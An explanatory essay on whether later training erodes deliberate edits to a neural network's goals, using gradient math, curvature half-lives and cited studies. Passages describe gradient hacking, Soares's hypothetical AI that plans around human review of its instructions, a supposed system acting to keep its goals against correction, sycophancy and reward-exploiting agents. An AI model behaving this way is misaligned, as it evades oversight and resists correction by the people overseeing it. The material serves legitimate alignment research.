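# Why changes to a neural network's goals are undone when further training opposes them

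## What is a goal edit, and what does further training do to a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and training is the procedure that adjusts them. A *goal edit* is a deliberate change to a trained network, meant to alter its goal. People can make one by changing parameters directly or by briefly training the network further toward one narrow result. Training often resumes afterwards, usually for unrelated reasons, and people often argue that an edit will gradually disappear if the new training does not reward it.

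### Weights, loss and the training step

Researchers call the parameters *weights*. Each weight is a number, and networks in current use have from a few million to hundreds of billions of them. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of data. The *gradient* has one entry for each weight, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the *learning rate* sets how far.

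Take a network with one weight, *w*, which outputs *w* and ought to output 5. Let the loss be (*w* − 5)², and let *w* start at 2, so that the loss is 9. The gradient is 2(*w* − 5) = −6. With a learning rate of 0.1 the step adds 0.6 to *w*, which becomes 2.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step is smaller, because the gradient has shrunk to −4.8. Real learning rates are usually far lower. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, settled on 0.0002 for agents that play a survival game of that name; at that rate the same step would take *w* from 2 only to 2.0012. (Their optimiser also rescales the gradients, so the figure gives only a rough idea of size.)

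Each training step depends only on the current weights and data, apart from the running averages of recent gradients that many optimisers keep. Suppose training has brought *w* to 5 and somebody then sets it to 8. The next step starts from 8 as if training had produced that value. The gradient is +6, and *w* moves back to 7.4. If the new loss did not involve *w*, the gradient would be zero and *w* would stay at 8. If the correct output for the new data were 8, the hand-set value would already be right.

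*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which the network learns to reproduce example answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss on each token of an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 1.39 for a token with probability 0.25 and 0.69 for one with probability 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, which makes the example answer more probable regardless of what the model would otherwise have written.

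In *reinforcement learning*, the network, usually called an agent, learns from the numerical rewards it collects by acting in an environment, rather than from supplied answers. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected, and less probable if it led to less. In Craftax, the agent earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points for each achievement, depending on difficulty, but only the first time in each episode. It also loses a tenth of a point for every point of damage it takes. Matthews and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from behaviour the agent has just produced, so an action the agent never tries brings neither reward nor penalty.

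The loss or reward, together with the data or situations on which training computes it, makes up the *training signal*.

### What counts as a goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so the goals "get the coin" and "run to the end" produced the same behavior and the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

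A *goal* here is whatever in a network determines how it acts when two aims that usually coincide call for different actions. Observers infer the goal from behaviour, and how reliable the inference is depends on which cases they test. For example, an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be aiming to move right or to reach a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

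Training can give a network preferences between options even when the reward never depended on choosing between them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then tested them in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Although the reward had never depended on choosing between those objects, the agents' choices followed a consistent pattern. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the rest.

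The same thing happens in language models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models had first trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. All of them then learned the task from the same examples, in which the most profitable ship was also the one the charter required. On new cases where these were different ships, the models trained on the profit documents chose the profitable ship 92% of the time, and those trained on the charter documents chose the charter's ship 90% of the time.

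None of this requires the network to represent its goal explicitly. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal requires such a representation; a thermostat "tries" to keep a room warm in some sense, but Jerry Fodor, among others, thought real goals needed more than that. Researchers do sometimes find explicit representations of goals in networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) identified eleven internal channels that tracked the location of the cheese in an agent trained to find it. By changing one of 32,768 activations (the numbers a network computes for each input), they could often send the agent to a square they chose, though this did not work for every square. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found that 122 attention heads, small components that move information between positions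 in a text, encoded a coding model's next sub-task before the model began to write it. Copying the heads' output into a half-written program in another programming language led the model to carry out the same operation there up to 96% of the time.

### Ways to make a goal edit

Interventions like these last only as long as someone applies them. They leave the weights unchanged, so later training has nothing to undo. A goal edit in the strict sense changes the weights.

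One way is to compute the change directly, without training. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a steering vector *v*, the average difference between a model's activations when it shows some trait and when it does not. Earlier methods add *v* to the activations while the model runs, but *Steer2Edit* adds a small matrix, λ*uk*ᵀ, to the weight matrix *W* of selected components. The direction *u* lies along *v*, so a component's output shifts only towards or away from the trait. The direction *k* is proportional to *W*ᵀ*v*, which makes the shift largest on inputs where the component's contribution to the trait was already large. The strength λ is zero for any component whose usual output has little to do with the trait. Sun and colleagues applied the method to safety, truthfulness and the length of a model's reasoning.

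Another way is to transplant weights from a retrained copy. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and then copied only some of the changed weights back into the original. Copying about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse at that size, and with one common optimiser small transplants failed unless the fine-tuning had included a penalty on changing weights. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues transplanted all the changes. They trained a base model on their documents and added the resulting weight difference to the publicly released, assistant-trained version of the same model.

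The simplest way to edit a goal is to train the network briefly, with examples or rewards chosen to produce the new goal. This is otherwise the same as ordinary training.

### An agent that took up cow hunting

A small experiment shows a goal edit from start to finish. In *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, Thomas Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million weights on Craftax for 1 billion steps. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.

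Bush first looked for a goal in the agent's activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations. The probes accurately predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. But probes given only the raw game observation did about as well, because the surroundings and inventory usually show what a competent player should do next. The activations therefore held no detectable information about goals beyond what was in the input. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors also failed to make it pursue other goals. Linear probes would miss a goal stored in a nonlinear form, so the agent may still represent goals, but the result contrasts sharply with that for the cheese-seeking agent.

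Bush had more success editing the weights. Bush retrained a copy of the agent for 50 million steps under a changed reward, such as one given only for killing cows, with a heavy penalty on changing the weights. Bush then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its average score over 1,000 episodes under the new reward. Bush did this for twelve rewards, including ones for hunting zombies, making torches, mining iron and placing stone on lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy.

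Five retraining runs on the same reward with different random seeds changed many of the same weights. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. The sets of weights changed for zombies and skeletons also overlapped, as one would expect since both goals involve fighting. When Bush transplanted two sets at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

Bush takes this only as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, not of a planner that could be directed at any target. That seems right. Ten of the twelve rewards were for things the ordinary game already rewards once per episode, so the transplant may only have strengthened habits the agent had, and Bush did not see how to use the method to install an arbitrary goal. It is still a goal edit by the behavioural definition, because an agent between a cow and a ladder to the next floor now chooses differently. Bush did no further training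 after the transplant, so the experiment does not show whether the new goal would have lasted.

### Why training goes on after an edit

Developers usually keep training a network after editing it. Brown and Young list the typical training stages of a modern frontier system: pretraining on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human judgements, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Developers intend some stages to shape a system's values and others to add ability, and a goal put in at one stage has to last through the later ones. For example, Baines and colleagues used the documents about dispatchers in *midtraining*, which is extra training on documents between pretraining and the later stages that shape an assistant. They followed this with general instruction training and then training on the task.

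Developers also continue training models they have already released, to add a skill, correct a fault that users have found, or build the next version from the existing weights. Anyone can do the same to a model whose weights are free to download. Directly edited networks can be trained further too. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, which produces an ordinary network that standard training software can handle. Someone who wanted the Craftax agent to reach the deeper floors of the game would most likely train it for longer on the game's own reward.

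### Opposed, neutral and agreeing edits

That last case is an *opposed* edit, one that makes the network score worse on the later training signal. In ordinary Craftax, the first cow of an episode earns one point. Later cows only relieve hunger, and an agent that stays on the surface to hunt them misses 3 points for entering the dungeon below and 5 or 8 for harder achievements further down. The agent will tend to get more reward in episodes where it happens to leave the cows alone, so training makes it more likely to do so. The drop in the agent's ordinary score is an inference from the rules, since Bush reports scores only under the new rewards.

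Suppose the further training takes place entirely on the lower floors. Cows live only on the surface, so the agent never meets one. The edit is then *neutral*, meaning that it leaves the score on the later signal unchanged. Edits are usually neutral because they affect behaviour only in situations absent from training. Exact neutrality is an idealisation. The zombie and skeleton weights overlap, which suggests that a transplant for cows could also alter how the agent fights other creatures, and the lower floors are full of those.

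If the further training gives a reward for every cow, as Bush's retraining did, it rewards the behaviour that the edit produced, so the edit is an *agreeing* one.

The same 50,000 weights are used in all three cases, so the terms describe the relationship between an edit and a particular course of later training, not the edit itself. Baines and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction for language models. They use "agreement" when the task examples favour the motive that midtraining instilled and "conflict" when the examples favour its rival. Their ambiguous examples, which fit both motives equally well, correspond to the neutral case. Real training data seldom fits just one of these cases. A run meant to add a skill may contain a few examples that contradict an earlier edit among thousands that are unrelated to it, and whoever assembled the data may not know that the edit exists.

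## What is the argument that training undoes opposed edits, and who makes it?

The expectation that the Craftax agent would lose its cow hunting under the game's own reward rests on a general argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The edit raises the loss on the data that later training uses.
2. Every weight that contributes to the rise has a nonzero gradient.
3. Each training step moves those weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
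4. Training lasts long enough to remove the whole rise.
5. Therefore, training removes the edit.

An opposed edit satisfies the first premise by definition. The claim that each step lowers the loss comes from calculus. If the gradient is *g* and the learning rate is η, a small step lowers the loss by about η‖*g*‖², where ‖*g*‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries. In the earlier one-weight example, the gradient was −6 and the learning rate was 0.1, so the formula gives a drop of 3.6. The loss fell from 9 to 5.76, a drop of 3.24. The difference comes from curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. This difference shrinks as the learning rate falls. With a learning rate above 1, each step in that example would overshoot the minimum so far that the loss would rise.

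The other two premises can fail. An edit may leave the network at a point where the loss is higher than before but the gradient is zero, because no small change lowers the loss. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a network, so that training does not update those weights. The argument also gives no rate of decay, so "long enough" could mean a hundred steps or more steps than anyone will ever run.

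### Why an opposed structure comes apart

Beren Millidge argued in detail for the premises about the gradient in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical danger in which part of a network influences how training changes the rest and so preserves an objective of its own. Millidge thinks this is close to impossible under gradient descent, which repeatedly steps against the gradient, when the data are fixed in advance. The same reasoning should apply more easily to a goal edit, which usually does nothing to protect itself.

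The argument depends on five properties of gradient descent. It updates all the weights at once, each according to its own effect on the loss, so no connected part of a structure is exempt. It moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It keeps no memory, so an update doesn't depend on whether a structure lowered the loss in the past or is about to lower it. It is first-order, so it measures the effect of each weight separately and ignores how changes to several weights would interact. It is also local, measuring only the effect of a tiny change from the present weights, so a cliff in the loss a short distance away doesn't affect the update.

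Steepest descent matters because some other methods accept any change that lowers the loss. A genetic algorithm, for example, makes random changes to whole networks and keeps the networks that score best. It might keep a version of the Craftax agent that fights better but still wastes time on cows, because its overall score improved. Gradient descent would tend to strengthen the fighting and weaken the cow hunting in the same step.

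Suppose that a structure H causes another part of the network, X, to give wrong outputs. According to Millidge, training will simultaneously change H's internal workings and its inputs, weaken the connections from H to X, make X less sensitive to H, and reduce X's influence on the final output. Millidge concludes that training removes every element of the harmful circuit.

This conclusion is a little too strong. Let the unwanted effect on the output be *a* × *b*, where *a* is a weight inside H and *b* is the weight connecting H to the rest of the network, and let the loss be (*ab*)². If *a* starts at 3 and *b* at 1, the gradient is 6 for *a* and 18 for *b*, so the connection at first weakens three times as fast. With small steps, training ends with *b* at 0 and *a* at about 2.83. The loss and the gradient for *a* are then both zero, so *a* stays close to the value the edit gave it, even though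 the unwanted behaviour has gone. The premises therefore establish only that the behaviour disappears on the training data, and much of the mechanism behind it may survive.

Millidge also offers an argument, not an experimental result. Millidge came to this view after failing to build gradient hackers by hand in toy networks, and concedes that this may reflect a lack of creativity more than the difficulty of the problem. The argument is weaker where the loss is badly conditioned, meaning very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Gradient descent moves slowly along the flat directions, and Millidge accepts that an opposed structure could last there for an entire training run. Methods that rescale the step in each direction would shorten the time it lasts.

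The network must also have no influence over the data it trains on. This is true of a model learning from a fixed collection of text but not of an agent in reinforcement learning, and Millidge leaves reinforcement learning out of the claim. That is a large exclusion, since reinforcement learning makes up two of the four stages that Brown and Young list for a modern frontier system.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, gives a more practical version of the argument. In its example, a model trains on text in which the speaker does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, so it gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Developers who want only the arithmetic might delete the part of the gradient that corresponds to pirate speech from every update. Goodfire says that this fails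 because the model still needs pirate speech to fit the data, so it finds another way to produce it.

The premises would lead one to expect this failure, because deleting one direction from the gradient leaves all the others, and some of them will usually lower the same loss. Goodfire gives no figures for the failure, though, and reports that training has not so far got around some of its other methods of changing the gradient. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, explained that the company tries to reshape the loss so that the gradient no longer points towards the unwanted behaviour, instead of trying to block updates. This amounts to removing the opposition.

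### Whether training removes what it does not reward

The argument's premises support only the claim that training removes what it opposes. People sometimes make the stronger claim that training removes anything it does not reward. The two claims differ on neutral edits, which training neither rewards nor penalizes.

A second example shows why. Suppose a network outputs *w* + *vc*, where *c* is 1 if a cow is in view and 0 otherwise, and the correct output is always 5. Training has brought *w* to 5 and *v* to 0, and somebody then sets *v* to 3. The gradient for *v* is 2(*w* + *vc* − 5)*c*. If later training includes situations with and without cows, *v* returns to 0 and *w* ends at 5. If no cow appears in later training, *c* is always 0, so the gradient for *v* is always 0 and *v* stays at 3 however long training lasts. It stays there even though this never lowers the loss, because training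 moves a weight only when moving it would change the loss.

Many training runs also use weight decay, a small pull on every weight towards zero, which would shrink *v* even without cows. But weight decay penalizes the weight itself, so an edit that adds weight is no longer strictly neutral.

One possible defense of the strong form is that a useless structure takes up weights that could be put to use. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued along these lines in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They wrote that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would make such planning less likely, because training could turn the circuitry behind the plan into "circuits that directly improve performance".

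How far this goes depends on whether the circuitry is active during training. If it is, a small change to some of its weights may well lower the loss, and training will gradually repurpose them. If it is completely inactive on the training data, its weights have a gradient of zero. They might become very useful after many changes, but gradient descent is local, so that possible benefit doesn't affect the next step.

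*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to the essay, raises a different objection, that a sufficiently capable system could have almost any goal and still do well in training, because it would understand that a high score served that goal. Training would then improve the system's ability to score well, but "won't really care about the goal contents". Such a goal would be neutral, so the weak form of the argument does not predict that training would remove it.

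The same author does not expect such a goal to last either. As training produces more general algorithms inside the network, the new algorithms may come with new goals, and nothing in the loss favours keeping the old ones. This seems to follow from the premises, since with zero gradient, training neither removes a goal nor preserves it. However, the author is reasoning about superhuman systems and offers no experiments. Researchers can test whether the goals of present-day networks affect their scores.

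### Removed tendencies that come back because they are useful

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another reason to expect a trained-out behaviour to return. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he imagines an AI that developers have trained against deception until it abandons any reasoning that resembles deceiving them. The AI sends instructions to a human-run laboratory, where long instructions are delayed because people review them. Its training keeps it from reasoning about the review, so it treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle. Its general problem-solving methods eventually produce a plan that avoids the review, though no single step resembles the deception that the developers trained against.

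Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and uses it only to illustrate a general claim. If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its objectives, that is a fact about the world, not a property of the AI's thoughts, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts will tend to discover it. Developers can train away particular deceptive thoughts with little loss, but the general methods that lead back to deception are the same ones that make the AI capable.

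This does not follow from the argument about loss. In Soares's story the old weights need not return, and the developers' training penalises deception throughout, so if the argument about loss applied, deception should stay away, at least in the situations that training covers. Soares's argument does not require further training, since an AI might combine methods it already had in a new way while people were using it. It does require that the AI's objectives still make the removed behaviour useful and that the AI is capable enough to find a way back to it.

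The two arguments therefore apply to different edits. Soares's argument is about edits that remove a means but leave the end in place, such as training an agent not to hunt cows while it still needs food. It gives no reason to expect an old goal to return after an edit has replaced it. In fact, one of the two solutions Soares considers is to give the AI objectives that deception would not help it achieve. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its methods deceptively, which Soares thinks would require a much better understanding of AI systems than penalising visible deception does.

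The argument is a thought experiment, but a milder version of the problem already concerns people who train language models. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, told The Cognitive Revolution that a model almost certainly needs to be able to work out what people think and want to be sycophantic, that is, to tell users what they would like to hear. A model also needs that ability to follow instructions well, so developers cannot remove it and have to prevent the model from using it for sycophancy.

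### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to change an AI system's ultimate goal, called retargeting the search. Wentworth assumes that advanced AI systems will have an internal concept of something people would want them to pursue, such as human values or what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach any target. If so, people with good enough tools for understanding networks could find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

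Wentworth assumed that training would continue after the edit. Wentworth expected that people would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, starting while the search was only partly formed, because the system might otherwise become misaligned before anyone made the edit. Wentworth does not mention erosion, but regular retargeting would also repair any erosion since the previous edit. The argument that training undoes opposed edits therefore does not refute the proposal, although it implies that retargeting might have to continue for as long as training does.

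How much erosion to expect depends on whether the edit lowers the system's score. Retargeting might not lower it if the new target led to the same behaviour in training as the old one. But some commenters on the post doubted that the system would remain as capable. One gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search with specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. The commenter said those shortcuts, and Stockfish's tables of solved endgames, would be useless if its target were changed to having as many pawns as possible. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps in finding a route to any square.

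If the doubters are right, even a retargeted system that tried to do its training tasks would do them less well, so training would oppose the edit. The shortcuts for the old target would also remain, which would probably make that target easier to restore. No experiment in the discussion settles whether the doubters are right, and the answer may well differ between systems. A chess engine depends heavily on shortcuts for one goal, while a language model has to serve a different goal in almost every conversation.

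Another commenter argued that a successful edit would not need repeating. Once a system was advanced enough to gain most of its new abilities from its own reasoning instead of from gradient descent, it would act to keep whatever goal it had. A correction made before then would be permanent if it survived changes in how the system understood the world. A mistake would presumably be permanent too, and Wentworth did not consider retargeting robust enough to try on a superintelligence, partly because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

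This reply assumes that ordinary training is no longer the main influence on the system. If training continues on a signal that opposes the corrected goal, the system's preference for keeping that goal does not by itself change the gradient. Millidge's argument would still apply, and the goal would last only if pursuing it did not lower the system's performance on that signal, or if the people in charge stopped training.

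## How fast does gradient descent undo an edit?

Near a minimum of the loss, the rate at which gradient descent undoes an edit can be calculated from the learning rate and the curvature in the direction of the edit. Curvature varies so widely within a single network that one part of an edit can vanish in a few steps while another part lasts longer than any training run.

### Half-lives

Suppose training has brought a network to a minimum, and somebody then moves the weights a distance *d* in one direction. Near the minimum the loss rises by about ½*cd*², where the curvature *c* is the second derivative of the loss in that direction. The gradient is *cd*, so a step with learning rate η moves the weights back by η*cd*. The distance that remains is

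*d* × (1 − η*c*),

and every further step multiplies it by the same factor. In the earlier example with the loss (*w* − 5)², *c* is 2 and η is 0.1, so the factor is 0.8. Setting *w* to 8 puts it 3 away from the minimum. One step leaves 2.4 of that distance, and ten steps leave 0.32.

When η*c* is small, the distance after *n* steps is close to *d* × e^(−η*cn*), so it halves every 0.693/(η*c*) steps (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). A network with many weights has equally many perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, and Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, give the same rule for all of them at once. Researchers call the table of second derivatives the *Hessian* and these curvatures its *eigenvalues*. Most edits have a part in many directions, and each part shrinks at its own rate. With a learning rate of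 0.0001 the rates are:

| Curvature | Half-life | Distance left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 693 steps | 0.005% |
| 1 | 6,930 steps | 37% |
| 0.01 | 693,000 steps | 99% |
| 0 | never halves | 100% |

The loss recovers much sooner than the weights do. If an edit moves the weights by 1 in a direction of curvature 10 and by 1 in a direction of curvature 0.01, the first part adds 5 to the loss and the second adds 0.005. After 10,000 steps, the added loss has fallen to about a thousandth of its original value, but the second part of the edit is almost intact. A developer who watched only the loss would wrongly conclude that training had undone the whole edit.

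The learning rate and the number of steps enter the formula only as a product, η*n*, the *effective training time*. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) use the same idea in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, where they treat a small learning rate as a short interval of time. Ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a thousand steps at 0.001 both give an effective time of 1. If the learning rate changes during the run, the effective time is the sum of the learning rates at each step. After an effective time *T*, training has removed the edit in directions where the curvature is well above 1/*T* and has barely changed it where the curvature is well below 1/*T*.

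### An edit that survives outside the training data

A model with two weights outputs *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Every training example has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 0. The weights start at (0, 0), where the loss is zero. An edit changes them to (1, 0), which raises the output on (1, 1) to 1. With squared error, the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)². Its gradient is the same for both weights, 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂), because the two inputs are always equal in the training data, so each step lowers both weights by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the weights to (0.8, −0.2), and the steps shrink as the weights approach (0.5, −0.5).

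The output on (1, 1) is 0 again. On the input (1, −1), which never occurs in training, the original weights gave 0 and the edited weights gave 1. The retrained weights still give 1.

This happens because the loss has a curvature of 4 in the direction where both weights rise together and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The edit (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which training removes, and (0.5, −0.5), which it leaves alone. An edit that training opposes can therefore contain a part that training does not affect. Training may restore the old behaviour in every situation it covers while the edit still determines what the network does elsewhere.

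The end point follows from a general result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018). In a linear model with more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If gradient descent reaches one of these settings, it reaches the one closest to its starting point. This is because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in the directions those inputs span. In the example, later training starts from the edited weights, (1, 0). The perfect settings form the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, −0.5). The original weights, (0, 0), are also on the line but farther away, and nothing in the procedure favours them.

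Real networks are not linear in their weights, but according to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020), the result also holds for a network's linear approximation around its starting weights, and very wide networks follow a path similar to the approximation's in training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of approximation to language model fine-tuning. The approximation should work best for short runs that change the weights little.

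### How flat trained networks are

How much of an edit survives depends on how many directions have almost no curvature, and several studies of trained networks have found that most do. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how a small change to a network's starting weights affects its final weights. Their network had 4,810 weights and learned to recognise small images of handwritten digits. Training left the change almost unaltered in about 3,000 directions, partly cancelled it in about 750, and magnified it in about 500.

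Changes in the 3,000 directions had almost no effect on the network's answers for new digits. On images of random noise, they affected its answers about as much as changes in other directions did, as in the two-weight example. When Belrose and Scherlis trained the network on noise instead of digits, there were very few such directions, so the flatness comes from the structure of the data. However, their experiment altered an untrained network, and further training could affect changes to a trained one differently.

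Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved trained networks step by step along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. In a network with 4,611 weights that had learned to remember three binary digits, nearly all the curvature lay in about 23 directions. An image classifier with 22 million weights lost less than 1% of its accuracy after they changed its weights by 1.3%, but its internal representations then resembled the original's less than those of separately trained models did.

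In one experiment, Huang and colleagues started with ten agents that had learned to follow the track in a boat-race game. A flawed reward paid 3 points each time an agent entered an arrow tile clockwise. They changed the agents' parameters in directions that kept this reward the same while making their behaviour as different as possible. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, collecting points without getting anywhere. An agent's goal, as judged by its behaviour, can therefore change without changing the reward it earns, at least when both goals earn that reward equally well.

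A count of flat directions overstates how many goal edits could survive in them, because moving along some flat directions doesn't change the network's output on any input. For example, many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs the same. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, in one class of these networks, the number of directions with zero curvature grows with the square of the width, whatever the data.

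Language models show a similar spread of curvatures. For a small model trained on Shakespeare, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports a largest curvature of about 217, with most of the others near zero. At the model's learning rate of 0.001, an edit in the sharpest direction would halve in about three steps. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ranked the curvatures of a language model with 150 million weights. From roughly the 100,000th to the 10 millionth, curvature fell as a power of the rank, with an exponent of about 0.96 for an approximation that leaves out negative curvature and about 0.65 for the Hessian itself. With an exponent of 0.96, a direction ten times farther down the list has a half-life about nine times as long. So there is no clear cutoff between the directions in which training undoes an edit and those in which the edit survives,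 and longer training gradually undoes edits in more directions.

Evidence for the largest models is limited. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spread of curvatures in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They could run only ten iterations of the estimating procedure and describe the result as only indicative. The estimate is too coarse to count the flat directions.

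### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, even where the loss is flat. With a strength of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001, it multiplies each weight by 0.999999 per step. A weight that does not affect the loss therefore halves in about 693,000 steps, the same half-life as for a curvature of 0.01.

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, whatever their values were before the edit. Suppose someone changes a weight from 5 to 8, and the change has no effect on the later loss. Weight decay brings the weight back to 5 after about 470,000 steps, then keeps shrinking it towards zero. If the edit had instead set the weight to 0, as people do when they delete a component, weight decay would help to keep it there. In the two-weight example, weight decay would slowly move the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (0, 0), which would be a full recovery only because the original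 weights were zero.

Where the loss has curvature *c*, it pulls a weight toward its old value *w*₀ while weight decay pulls it toward zero. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the weight settles at *cw*₀/(*c* + 0.01). This is within 0.1% of the old value when the curvature is 10, and half the old value when it is 0.01.

### Adam

Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes the steps for different weights similar in size even when their gradients are very different.

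The half-life then depends on the rescaled curvature, which is *c* divided by the typical size of that weight's gradient. For a weight with a curvature of 0.01 and a typical gradient of 0.001, the rescaled curvature is 10. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the half-life falls from 693,000 steps to 693. If an edit produces a steady gradient in one direction, dividing the gradient by its typical size gives a value near 1, and the weight moves back by about one learning rate per step. An edit of 0.1 would then last about 1,000 steps, whatever the curvature. In practice the gradient varies from batch to batch, which slows the return.

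If an edit shows only in rare situations, a few contradictory examples in a long run could do more to it under Adam than under plain gradient descent. Meterez and colleagues point out that Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks towards zero while a weight receives no gradient, so the next gradient can cause a spike. With the usual settings, which keep 90% of the running average of gradients and 99.9% of the running average of their squares at each step, one isolated gradient moves the weight by about 30 times the learning rate in total, however small that gradient was. A weight whose gradient is always exactly zero moves only through weight decay. The variant AdamW applies that decay separately from the rescaling, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so the half-life of 693,000 steps still holds.

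Rescaling also changes where training ends. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with a fixed rescaling, training ends at the solution closest to the starting point, with distance rescaled to match. If *w*₁ moved four times as fast as *w*₂ in the two-weight example, training would end at (0.2, −0.2), and the output on (1, −1) would be 0.4 instead of 1. Adam's rescaling changes during training, so no equally simple rule applies. In the simulations of *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020), gradient descent reached the smallest weights that fit the data and Adam reached different weights.

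### Where the formula stops working

The half-lives assume that the loss is a quadratic bowl with a fixed shape. Meterez and colleagues tested this assumption at several points in training a language model by replacing the true loss with a quadratic approximation and training on that for the next tenth of the run. When they started 10% of the way through, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run. When they started 80% of the way through, it did so for 5% to 7% of the run. This suggests that the half-lives may be more accurate for edits to finished models, although the test used the original training data and unedited weights.

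A large edit may move the weights outside the region where a quadratic approximation of the loss holds. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model's weights are moved in random directions, performance hardly changes up to a certain distance and then collapses, whereas a quadratic loss would rise smoothly. An edit might also carry the weights over a barrier, after which training would lead to a different minimum.

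The formula can also fail close to the minimum, in the sharpest directions. When each step uses all the data, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it is near 2/η. The factor 1 − η*c* is then about −1, so the formula predicts that an edit in that direction would change sign at every step and never shrink. Cai and colleagues found that the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million weights often runs near this limit, but not when the learning rate or the batch is small enough. Meterez and colleagues found that small batches bring training to a similar limit caused by noise. Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature in every run. In those directions the factor is above 1, so the formula predicts that an edit would grow forever, but the loss stayed stable.

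Even where the curvature is zero, an edit may still decay because training normally uses a random batch at each step, which adds noise. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that this noise can make the weights drift slowly along a flat valley. The drift becomes substantial after about 1/η² steps, or 100 million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Weight decay at the strength above would act more than a hundred times sooner. Under one common model of the noise, the weights drift towards flatter parts of the valley, which may not be where they were before the edit.

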